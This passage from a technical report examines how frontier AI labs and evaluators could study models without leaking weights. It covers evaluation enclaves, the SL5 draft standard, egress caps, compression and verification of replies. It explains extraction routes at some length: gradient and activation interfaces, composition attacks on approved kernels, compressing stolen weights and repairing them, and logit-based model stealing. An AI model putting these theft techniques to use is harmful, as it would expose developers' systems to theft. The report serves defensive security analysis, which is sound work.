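The test is part of a larger design. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes placing the model in an enclave behind an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which would return analytical signals about the model and never its weights. Four operations make up the access that McCann-Sayles and Verma list:

- **Activation capture** records activations, as vllm-lens did in the test.
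- **Representation steering** changes some of the activations to see how the output responds.
- **Expert-routing analysis** applies to models that send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and records which ones they use.
- **Input gradients** measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly.

A governed exit would restrict and monitor what the evaluator takes away. The proposal also describes three setups that divide trust differently between the parties, intended to encourage more developers to take part.

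An interface that never returns weights can still reveal them. For one step of a model, y = Wx, the gradient of an output with respect to an input is

∂yᵢ / ∂xⱼ = Wᵢⱼ

which is a weight. The gradient across an entire model mixes together the weights of many layers and gives away much less. But an interface that let users choose any pair of neighbouring layers would hand over the table W one row at a time. Activations carry the same danger, as the earlier example of saved activation files showed. The interface would have to limit which layers a user can combine, and the exit would have to keep track of everything each user has already taken out.

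Most of this has yet to be built. According to the proposal, enclaves are ready for production, but the layer that produces the signals still has to be built and tested. The Tinfoil test showed that an existing research tool runs in an enclave at a tolerable speed, and Pour Demain also demonstrated a system for controlling access. The test did not show that the exit would stop a determined evaluator from reconstructing weights, and GLM-5.1 was a poor subject for that question because anyone can download it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist.

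### RUSI's access-risk matrix

A developer who is deciding how much to show an evaluator needs some idea of what each kind of access puts at risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, offer a matrix for this purpose. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. It rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. Part of it looks like this:

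| Evaluator's access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Not rated | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Using the servers that run it | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

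A "high" rating means that the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. Asking a model questions carries a medium risk of theft, because a competitor can train an imitation on the answers. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative because they rest on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion. A developer can therefore use the matrix to guide judgement, much like the Five Safes, but not to estimate how likely a theft is.

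It is also too coarse to assess Pour Demain's proposal. A single row covers reading activations, architecture and weights, and it is rated high for theft because people could copy the weights directly. An interface that returned only carefully limited activations would presumably deserve a lower rating.

Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves as a control against theft, along with logging and reviewing what evaluators do. They also want developers to review patterns in the questions, which could reveal an attempt to imitate the model. A developer cannot do this in a double-blind evaluation, because the evaluator keeps the questions secret. The developer also cannot see whether the evaluator has found a way past the model's safeguards, a harm for which the matrix rates question access as high risk. The two sides could perhaps agree on monitoring software that runs inside the enclave and raises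 an alarm without revealing the questions, but they would have to review that software too.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Developers can also avoid most of this infrastructure by vetting a few outsiders and treating them like staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that they have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and that the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

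Anthropic compares METR's evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. They also resemble the sworn researchers in a census data centre, but face looser controls on their output. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, which include customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

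Embedded evaluators can do things that no enclave allows, such as asking an engineer why a test gave a strange result, reading internal documents, and changing their plans the same afternoon without a second organisation approving new code. This is much closer to how researchers explore an unfamiliar checkpoint. But such access depends on trusting each person and keeping their accounts secure, so a company can give it to only a few people. Evaluators working on the company's equipment would also find it hard to keep their test questions from the company.

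Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Enclaves make tests easier to repeat, because attestation leaves a signed record of exactly which software ran. A company could have embedded evaluators work out what to test, then use enclaves to run the finished tests for organisations it has not vetted.

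## Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft standard and access rules at AI laboratories

The Gemini pilot used a secure enclave for a single round of tests. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, describes a permanent environment where a laboratory's own staff would train, run and study its most valuable models. It is the closest design so far to a trusted research environment for weights instead of records, though no laboratory is known to have built one. The published rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are looser.

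### An isolated network with a second one inside it

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, which consulted security staff from several AI laboratories. Its design has two layers. Staff develop models on the outer layer, the SL5 network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This network can span several sites, including city offices, joined by encrypted lines. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which hold the protected weights and every system that reads them. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

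The layers have different rules for code. In the outer network, researchers can run programs that nobody has fully reviewed, including experiments written by AI models, if they run in a confined environment with few privileges. Training, inference (running a finished model), fine-tuning and interpretability work need the weights, so they take place in an enclave, where only tested and signed code may run.

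Signing works much like the attestation reports described earlier. Once a program passes its tests, staff use a secret key to sign the program's hash. The AI chips hold the matching public key and will not run the program if even one character has changed. The draft also bans interactive coding in an enclave, so a researcher cannot look at one layer of a model and then type a command to examine the next.

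Software in the outer network can still query a model in an enclave through a controlled interface. Researchers who need only the model's answers therefore avoid most of these restrictions, although the answers count towards a cap on outgoing data. Hardware enforces this cap, so it would hold even if an intruder took over the enclave's software. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need. Otherwise, the task force says, a laboratory would need different controls.

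### One interpretability experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher suspects that a new checkpoint internally represents whether a statement is true. She wants to give it 5,000 true and false statements, record the activations of one layer, and train a probe on them to distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

The AI researcher would write her program in the outer network. Every computer on that network must be in a "red zone", a room built to standards for US intelligence facilities, normally without windows and always without wireless devices. An OpenSAFELY user, by contrast, can write her code at home. The AI researcher could test her program for errors on a less sensitive model, since the draft lets such models run outside the enclaves. This model would serve the same purpose as OpenSAFELY's dummy data, probably better, because even a small trained model produces real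 activations.

If she downloaded the statements, they would first go to a staging area. Software there screens them for text meant to poison or manipulate a model, and people review whatever it flags. OpenSAFELY doesn't need this step because it doesn't let users import data.

Next, reviewers would test her program and sign it. OpenSAFELY has no equivalent step, because its server runs whatever code the researcher submits once NHS England has approved the project. If she found nothing in layer 40 and wanted to try layer 41, she would need a new signature, unless the signed program already let her choose the layer. She therefore has a strong reason to write flexible programs, but programs that can do more are harder to review.

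The results could also take too long to export. If the layer produces 10,000 numbers for each token and each statement has 20 tokens, the activations would fill about 2 gigabytes. Exporting them at RAND's proposed 400 kilobytes an hour would take almost seven months. The task force suggests processing data inside the enclave to avoid this. She could train the probe there and take out only its accuracy, which is a few bytes.

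In OpenSAFELY, two trained people would read that result before releasing it. The SL5 draft relies instead on the cap and on monitoring for unusual traffic and hidden data. It therefore concentrates human effort on the code rather than on the results, as OpenSAFELY does. This makes sense because a checker could not recognise weights by eye.

The researcher's result would still be inside the outer network. The draft describes in detail how data enter that network but gives no comparable procedure for releasing findings for publication. OpenSAFELY has a release procedure for its approved tables. A laboratory that wanted to publish safety research would have to add its own, probably with output checkers.

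The staffing rules could be an even greater obstacle. The task force sorts employees into five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest level, the custodians of the weights, may enter a red zone without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Since every computer on the network is in a red zone, the rules, taken literally, would require a custodian to accompany each ordinary researcher at her desk. The task force may not intend this. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads it, said in her 2025 talk *Security* that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

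### Stealing weights with permitted operations

Operations that have each been approved and signed can still be unsafe in combination. An AI chip runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and an ordinary processor, the host, controls their order. The task force warns that an attacker who controlled the host could run approved operations in an order that extracts the weights. It calls this a composition attack and says that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

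Two routine operations are enough to show the danger. One multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W, and the other copies a result from the chip to the host. Let the table be

```
W = | 2  5 |
    | 1  3 |
```

If the host supplies x = (1, 0), the multiplication gives (2, 1), which is the first column of W. With x = (0, 1) it gives (5, 3), the second column. An attacker who copies out both results has all of W. A laboratory cannot ban either multiplying or copying out, because the chip has to multiply for every token and copy out the model's final answer. It needs to prevent a copy immediately after a multiplication, when the result would normally go on to the next layer. The problem resembles differencing in official statistics.

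The task force considers two remedies. In the first, the chip's built-in software checks that operations arrive in an approved order and blocks, for example, any copying out before the last layer has finished. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, works this way and does not trust the host. But a laboratory would need the chip's manufacturer to provide the feature, and the task force notes that hardware security features take years to develop.

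The second remedy is to join many small operations into one large one, known as a fused kernel. The host can start a fused kernel but cannot stop it halfway and collect an intermediate result. Engineers would have to verify that no approved kernel leaks weights, alone or in combination with others. This remedy needs no help from the manufacturer, but it may make the laboratory's software considerably more complicated.

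Both remedies suit a model that runs the same way every time, so they are awkward for interpretability research. Recording activations means copying out intermediate results, which is also what the attacker does. In Pour Demain's test, the recording tool forced the host to send every instruction separately, which fused kernels would prevent. A laboratory could approve a kernel that records one layer and returns only averages, but a researcher with a new method would need a new kernel. The task force lists the feasibility of these remedies for interpretability as an open question. Neither remedy would stop someone from combining the results of many approved experiments, so the cap would have to limit that kind of theft.

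### A preliminary draft with a deadline

The draft is version 0.1, and the task force expects to revise it substantially. It mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. It is meant to enable laboratories to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

The schedule is tight because the draft is mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research, and OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a change of course, automated research will probably arrive before SL5 security.

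Among the questions the task force has left open are these:

- Can a private company vet its staff well enough, or does it need the government's help?
- Can any software reliably detect poisoned or manipulative data? Current methods fail against sophisticated attackers.
- Can encryption protect long-distance lines between sites from the most capable states? The draft already requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives, which may make it infeasible to train one model at several sites.
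- How low should the cap on outgoing data be?
- Will suitable chips be available in time? NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the host for part of their memory protection, and commercial designs do not try to resist physical attack.
- Is it worth much for a company to certify its own secure rooms?
- Can employers monitor staff this closely in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois?

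The level of the cap and the feasibility of the two remedies matter most to a researcher, because they determine what she can take out and which experiments she can run.

### What the laboratories have published

Thiergart estimated informally in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few were perhaps adopting parts of SL4. Three documents give more detail about access to weights: Anthropic's May 2025 report on security measures, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

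| Company | Described as in place | Planned or conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A second person approves each request; access expires; early limits on outgoing data | Tighter limits; possibly networks with no outside connection |
| OpenAI | Several people approve access to storage that holds weights; access expires | No comparable plan in the 2024 post |
| Google DeepMind | Background checks and access restrictions | For more capable models, possible measures against one person gaining access alone, and isolation of weights |

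An Anthropic employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The second person approves the employee's access, whereas a reviewer under the SL5 draft would approve the employee's code. Anthropic also requires cryptographic signatures on changes to the code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. These signatures show who made a change, but they do not make a chip reject unsigned programs.

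The measures belong to ASL-3, a security standard Anthropic set for itself. ASL-3 does not cover theft by "sophisticated insiders," whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. Most interpretability researchers would fit that definition, so under ASL-3 Anthropic does not promise to stop them from stealing a checkpoint. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company probably falls short of its commitments even against attackers the standard does cover, such as corporate espionage teams.

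Rules about weights also don't prevent people from gaining access to a model in other ways. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's interface and used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Such a key lets someone question a model but not copy it.

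Anthropic was still strengthening its protection of weights in late 2026. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that the new model would require a higher standard than the company then had.

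**OpenAI.** OpenAI's 2024 post describes an approval system much like Anthropic's. In a security statement for its government partnership programme, OpenAI also promises that nobody will gain access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. Particle News' *OpenAI completes comprehensive security overhaul to shield AI models* describes further changes from July 2025. Employees can see algorithms only for projects they are cleared for, and computers running proprietary systems have no internet access by default. These changes mainly protect research ideas rather than weights.

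A more recent overhaul at OpenAI addresses the risk that the models themselves might misbehave. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company now halts a suspicious process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Google DeepMind's framework ties RAND's security levels to what a model can do. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and says this may include measures to prevent "unilateral access". It recommends SL4, which may include isolating the weights, for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities. The SL5 Task Force would want a higher level at about the same stage.

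These are recommendations, and Google can accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google argues that SL4 is worthwhile only if the whole field adopts it. A review by the research organisation GovAI, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes new measures against insiders but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

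None of the three companies appears to have published how many employees can reach its weights or how often approvers refuse a request. It is also unclear whether their interpretability researchers work on the weights files directly or through a restricted interface. OpenSAFELY, by comparison, publishes the name of everyone who runs a program. If a laboratory did the same, attackers would know whom to target, but it could publish the totals at much less risk.

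## How much of a model could leave through approved results

A cap on outgoing data, like the one in the SL5 draft, can protect weights but not health records, because the two secrets differ greatly in size. One bit can reveal whether a patient has HIV, so a limit low enough to block that fact would block every other result too. A single weight is useless on its own, because a thief needs most of the file to run the model.

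### A thousand days

Suppose that a checkpoint takes up 1 terabyte and that a laboratory lets its researchers take out 1 gigabyte of results a day. The whole file could not leave in less than

1,000 gigabytes / 1 gigabyte per day = 1,000 days

which is nearly three years, even if every byte of the results were stolen. A gigabyte a day is also generous for research. It would hold 100,000 tables of 10 kilobytes each, whereas Germany's JoSuA system allows a project at most 64 megabytes a month.

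An egress limit applies whatever method a thief uses. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes of anything, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Output checking offers no such guarantee, because a checker has to recognise a disclosure to stop it. But the limit must cover all researchers together. If ten of them could each take out a gigabyte a day, they could pool their results and remove a one-terabyte model file in 100 days.

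A slow theft gives the laboratory more time to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that security staff have the same probability p of detecting the theft on any given day. The thief then remains undetected for T days with probability

(1 − p)^T

If p is 1%, a theft lasting 1,000 days succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. The model also loses value during that time as competitors release better ones.

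### How far the weights themselves shrink

A thief could shrink the file before taking it. Developers already store weights with fewer digits to make models cheaper to run, but they can't reduce the precision very far before the model becomes slow or inaccurate. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could shrink the file by a factor of 16 to 100, because she can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with further training.

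The lower figure has better support. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight, which they count as a 16-fold reduction. They then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train the original. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.6%. Random weights given the same training did no better than guessing, so the compressed file had clearly preserved the original model's knowledge. For Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, they suggest that a 160-fold reduction may be possible. They projected this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not show that the resulting model worked.

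Compression changes the arithmetic considerably for a 1-terabyte model:

| Cap on outgoing data | Full file | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte a day | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 62 days | 10 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's example) | 285 years | 18 years | Almost 3 years |

With a 1% daily chance of detection, a theft lasting 62 days succeeds a little over half the time, and one lasting 10 days succeeds 90% of the time. A laboratory should therefore base its cap on the smallest copy that a thief could repair. RAND's looser suggestion, a yearly output below 1% of the size of the weights, would allow almost 10 gigabytes a year for this model, about the size of a copy compressed 100-fold.

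Two other defences make a partial or completed theft less useful. Hidden marks in the weights would let the owner identify a stolen copy, and Brown and colleagues found that they take few resources to add and are fairly hard to remove. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests regularly shuffling the order of a model's neurons. Shuffling leaves the model's answers unchanged, but pieces copied before and after a shuffle no longer fit together.

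### Customers need a much higher limit

A company that sells access to its model cannot cap outgoing data at a gigabyte a day, because it has to send answers to its customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day and whose model is about the same size. A cap just high enough for that traffic would delay a thief by only one day.

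Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had argued that the ratio of a model's lifetime output to its size might be manageable. At the time, developers who wanted the most capable model for their money trained it on roughly 20 tokens per weight. A company that expected to spend far more on answering customers than on training would usually gain more by training a better model. Redwood concluded that a laboratory's best model would probably send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its own size. For a one-terabyte model, a terabyte a day would come to 365 times the model's size in a year. That is compatible with the forecast, but a simple cap that allowed so much output would not provide much protection.

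The post, whose author was not a security expert, gave a chance of about 25% that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building. It gave about 60% to the weaker claim that serious work on limits would provide a useful extra defence. It also proposed that researchers use servers next to the ones that hold the weights, behind a tighter limit of their own, because much research data never needs to leave the local network. The SL5 draft has a similar arrangement.

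Anthropic is the only one of the three companies discussed earlier whose published security measures include such limits on outbound data. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them preliminary and more experimental than the company's other controls. Because of the limits, the company had to find out how data were leaving its systems, which had the early benefit of helping it detect intrusions. It expected the limits to become low enough that a thief would have great difficulty removing the weights before someone noticed. It did not say how low they were in 2025.

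### Shrinking the text that leaves

Text compresses much better than weights, so a company can lower the cap if it compresses its answers before they cross the boundary. Redwood Research's design places a weak model, which the company would not mind losing, on both sides. The strong model writes an answer inside, and software there encodes it using the weak model's predictions. A token to which the weak model gives probability p costs about

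log₂(1/p) bits

so one with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. The weak model outside makes the same predictions and reverses the encoding. The more predictable an answer is, the less data has to leave.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured the savings on real conversations between users and chatbots. They also trained adapters for ten topics, such as programming and creative writing, to improve the weak model's predictions. In a separate test on competition mathematics, they asked the strong model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compressing them. The last column applies their results to the provider that sends out 1 terabyte a day:

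| Method | Size after compression | Minimum time to remove 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 day |
| Weak model | 18% | 5 to 6 days |
| Weak model with an adapter for the topic | 9% to 10% | 10 to 11 days |
| Brief rewriting (mathematics only) | 3% to 4% | 26 to 29 days |

The most extreme method sends out only ten bits, compared with about 18,000 for a typical full answer to a competition problem. Claude Haiku, a small model, drafts a solution and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. Claude Opus, a larger model, answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions don't need to cross the boundary, because the computers inside can run their own copy of Haiku to predict them. Depending on the benchmark, Haiku then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that Opus could solve but Haiku had initially failed.

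Those results overstate how much Opus helped. Haiku improved almost as much on some benchmarks when it answered its own questions. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it recovered 19% by itself and 23% with Opus, and on competition mathematics it did better alone. Opus had also been given the correct answers when it replied, which it would not have in normal use. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. The method is therefore far from replacing ordinary answers, whereas the lossless compression in the second and third rows keeps every word. However, lossless compression requires both copies of the weak model to calculate exactly the same probabilities, and small rounding differences between machines can make an answer undecodable.

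Compression would help researchers less than customers, because most of their output consists of numbers.

### Checking that replies are genuine

An egress limit restricts how much data leaves, but an intruder who controls a server could use the allowance to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. Inference verification can restrict this. A laboratory records each prompt and reply, along with the random seed used to choose the tokens, and a separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of the requests and compares the results.

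This works because a seed controls the model's random choice of tokens, so the program should pick the same tokens again when given the same prompt and seed. Rounding differences between runs, however, leave the choice open at about 2% of positions. Someone who could send any of 100,000 tokens at every position would convey about 17 bits per token. That falls to an average of 1/50 of a bit if she can choose at only one position in 50, and only between two tokens.

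Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the largest, they limited what an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false-positive rate below 1%. A theft that would have taken one day would then take more than 200 days. The checks take relatively little compute because the trusted server can process a finished reply all at once instead of token by token, and it needs to examine only a sample.

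The gain does not multiply with the gain from compression. Encoding a reply more compactly leaves the number of tokens unchanged, and verification limits how much an intruder can hide in each token. The method also relies on several demanding assumptions:

- Nobody has tampered with the trusted server or the logs.
- The intruder cannot predict which replies the server will check.
- No information escapes by other routes, such as the timing of messages.

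Verification also does not stop a program that reveals weights as part of its intended behaviour. Rerunning a researcher's job would prove that the results came from the code her reviewers signed. If that code writes out enough activations to solve for a layer, the second run will produce the same activations and the check will pass. Verification is therefore much more useful against an intruder on a laboratory's servers than against a researcher who has persuaded reviewers to approve a program that leaks weights.

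### What logits revealed in 2024

A model's ordinary answers can contain information about its weights, even when nobody has tampered with the server. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on commercial models, with OpenAI's permission.

The last layer of a language model turns a list of activations a into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the list by a table of weights W:

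z = Wa

The length of the list is called the hidden dimension, or width, of the model. It is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. To see why that matters, take a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two:

```
W = | 1  0 |
    | 0  1 |
    | 1  1 |
```

The activations (2, 5) give the logits (2, 5, 7), and (4, 1) gives (4, 1, 5). Someone who saw only the logits would soon notice that the third is always the sum of the first two. Only two of the three numbers are independent, so the width must be two. Every set of logits therefore lies on a plane in three-dimensional space. A real model's logits likewise lie in a space with only as many dimensions as the model's width, and standard linear algebra can count those dimensions.

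The same analysis recovers W, but only up to a linear transformation. The logits would not change if every weight in W were doubled and every activation halved, or if the activations were mixed in any other reversible linear way and W undid the mixing. An outsider therefore cannot tell which of these versions the developer uses.

For less than $20 in fees, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the final layer of one of these versions would cost under $2,000, but did not try. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but it also let customers adjust the scores of tokens they chose, and combining the two features revealed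 the complete logits. Each feature was harmless enough alone, much like the permitted operations that the SL5 Task Force worries about.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them, which made the attack impossible or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues also suggest defences such as forbidding customers to use the two features in the same request and adding noise to the logits. All of these defences make the service somewhat less useful. For example, some legitimate customers adjust scores to keep a model's output in a required format.

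No one appears to have extended the method to deeper layers of a commercial model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) offers an explanation based on toy models. In one of them, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a table below the last layer could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries could reveal them. It is unknown whether the same barrier exists in full-sized models. Khilar also found that as noise grew, the reconstruction of the final layer, W, became steadily less accurate, but the width remained exactly recoverable even when the noise was about as large as the logits. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) takes a different approach and proves that an algorithm can learn certain language models from their logits, assuming that a model's logits across many prompts have a similarly simple structure.

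The 2024 finding is consistent with the arithmetic of egress limits. The final layer is only a small part of a large model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 8,192, that layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. To recover those weights, an outsider also has to receive at least as much data as they contain. Learning the width takes far less data, because a number such as 8,192 fits in 14 bits.

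### Short facts, adapters and imitations

Architectural facts are small enough to fit within any practical cap on output. A researcher could report a model's width, its number of layers or an unusual training method in one sentence, or remember it. As with medical records, a laboratory needs people to review results before release and contracts that bind researchers afterwards. These facts are usually worth far less than the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing a model's final layer, and many of a laboratory's own researchers already know the architecture. The danger is greater with outside evaluators, who may work with several competing companies.

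Adapters fall between a sentence and a full checkpoint. The usual kind, called LoRA, leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

new W = W + BA

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows. Together, A and B would hold 320,000 numbers, compared with 100 million in W. Adapters for a hundred such tables would take up 64 megabytes at two bytes per number and could leave in about an hour and a half under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day. RAND's hourly limit would delay them by less than a week. Stealing an adapter makes little sense if its model stays secret, but if a company has fine-tuned a model that anyone can download, the adapter may be the only secret it has.

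The cap on approved results should therefore depend on how much of the model a thief does not already have. A laboratory that releases one checkpoint and keeps a slightly improved version private should not base its cap on the full size of the private file.

Distillation copies a model's behavior without taking its weights, by training another model to imitate a large number of its answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at two bytes per token, take up 2 gigabytes, which is two days' allowance in the first example. A cap suitable for research would therefore do little to prevent distillation, and one suitable for customers would do nothing. Brown and colleagues note that the imitations usually perform much worse than the original, so distillation is a weaker form of theft than taking the weights. Carlini and colleagues left open whether extracting weights through queries adds any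 danger beyond that of distillation.

If a model is already on sale, its written answers would give a researcher little that a paying customer could not get. Answers from an unreleased checkpoint need more care. Full logits also include the model's score for every alternative token, so they are probably more useful for training an imitation than the same number of written answers. A laboratory could keep transcripts and logits on its own systems and let researchers take out scores, averages and a few quoted examples.

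### What a budget for a checkpoint would count

Differencing works on models as well. Suppose that, according to their logs, one job used 40.0 gigabytes of memory with a certain layer loaded and another used 38.4 gigabytes without it. The layer takes up 1.6 gigabytes, so at two bytes per weight it has about 800 million weights, a figure that appears in neither log. Like a census office, a laboratory that wants to hide its model's architecture cannot easily predict which harmless figures will reveal a secret when combined.

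Combining results is a much less serious problem for the weights themselves. It can reveal a number that appears in none of the results, but it cannot produce more information than they contain. To solve for a table of 100 million weights, a thief needs at least 100 million independent numbers of similar precision. One successful subtraction can expose a person in a census, whereas a thief of weights would need billions of them. An egress limit covers every combination, so the laboratory does not have to work out which results are related.

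It is possible to prove this. Suppose that a secret consists of n random bits and that everything released about it amounts to b bits. There are only 2^b possible releases, and a thief can make only one best guess for each. She therefore recovers the whole secret with a probability of at most

2^b / 2^n

If a secret is 10 bits long and the release is 7 bits, someone who sees the release can guess correctly for at most 128 of the 1,024 possible secrets, a chance of one in eight. If a checkpoint is 8 trillion bits and the release is 8 billion, the chance of guessing the whole checkpoint is practically zero. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proved bounds of this form for replies that pass their verification test.

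Like the privacy budget in differential privacy, this budget adds up across releases and holds whatever method the attacker uses. But its guarantee is much weaker, because differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about each person, while a budget of b bits lets a thief learn any b bits she likes, including the complete architecture. The proof also assumes that the weights are random and that the thief must recover them exactly, but real weights can be compressed, and she would be satisfied with a damaged copy that she could repair. There appears to be no published proof of how well someone could imitate a model from a given amount of data about it.

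Differential privacy itself would be a poor substitute. Adding enough noise to hide the effect of any single weight would protect something nobody needs to keep secret. Hiding the combined effect of all the weights would make the results useless, since researchers want to learn how the whole model behaves.

A workable budget would count everything leaving the enclave that a researcher can influence, including logs, error messages and the number and names of files. It would limit the total over the life of the model as well as the daily rate, because a thief could save small amounts over several years. A single total should probably cover all the checkpoints from a training run. Neighbouring checkpoints are often similar, so someone who took a different part from each of 100 checkpoints might assemble a usable model even if each checkpoint had stayed within its own budget.

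If a thief could compress the 1-terabyte model by a factor of 100, a useful copy would take up 10 gigabytes. If the laboratory wanted a tenfold margin, it would approve at most 1 gigabyte of results in total. Split equally among 50 researchers, that is 20 megabytes each, which is enough for about 2,000 tables of 10 kilobytes but not for the 2 gigabytes of activations in the earlier experiment on true and false statements.

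## The adversaries each kind of system is built to stop

A cap on outgoing data works equally well against a careless researcher and a foreign spy. Research data facilities chose most of their other safeguards with their own users in mind, so how well those safeguards work depends much more on who the attacker is.

### The analyst who makes mistakes

Health and statistical agencies expect most trouble to come from honest researchers whose names and employers they know. Such a researcher might publish a table with a small count, leave a file in the wrong folder or lend a colleague her password. She gains nothing from identifying a patient and could lose her access to the data, so agencies rely heavily on training and contracts.

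Much of the evidence on how these people behave comes from Felix Ritchie and his colleagues. Ritchie and Welpton (2014) argue that a facility can build a good security culture with "the carrot rather than the stick", and that users can strengthen a system even though security experts usually regard people as the weak link. They base this on one environment, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often.

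Threats of prosecution seem to have little effect. *Teaching researchers about data protection law*, a blog post from the University of the West of England, gives several reasons: successful prosecutions are lacking, researchers don't think of themselves as lawbreakers, and data holders have an obvious reason not to publicise a breach. The training course it describes therefore emphasises reputation, funding, future employment and access to data. The lack of prosecutions could mean that researchers rarely misuse data, or that data holders rarely notice or report misuse.

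Stricter contracts may not help much either. Alves and Ritchie found no strong evidence that users' behaviour improves in proportion to the strictness of their licence. Some agencies also worry that a user will recognise somebody in a file by chance and tell others. Ritchie argues in *Spontaneous recognition* that chance recognition poses no meaningful risk, and that worrying about it leads agencies to restrict data too much, especially data on businesses. He thinks the standard models of deliberate attack already cover the danger of re-identification.

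### Two kinds of breach at UK Biobank

UK Biobank's GitHub exposures fit this pattern well. Journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and the researchers responsible still had the data on their own systems. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that UK Biobank confirmed the exposures and said they were unintentional. According to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, more than 22,000 researchers have used the resource, so the 80 takedown notices amount to about one for every 275 researchers.

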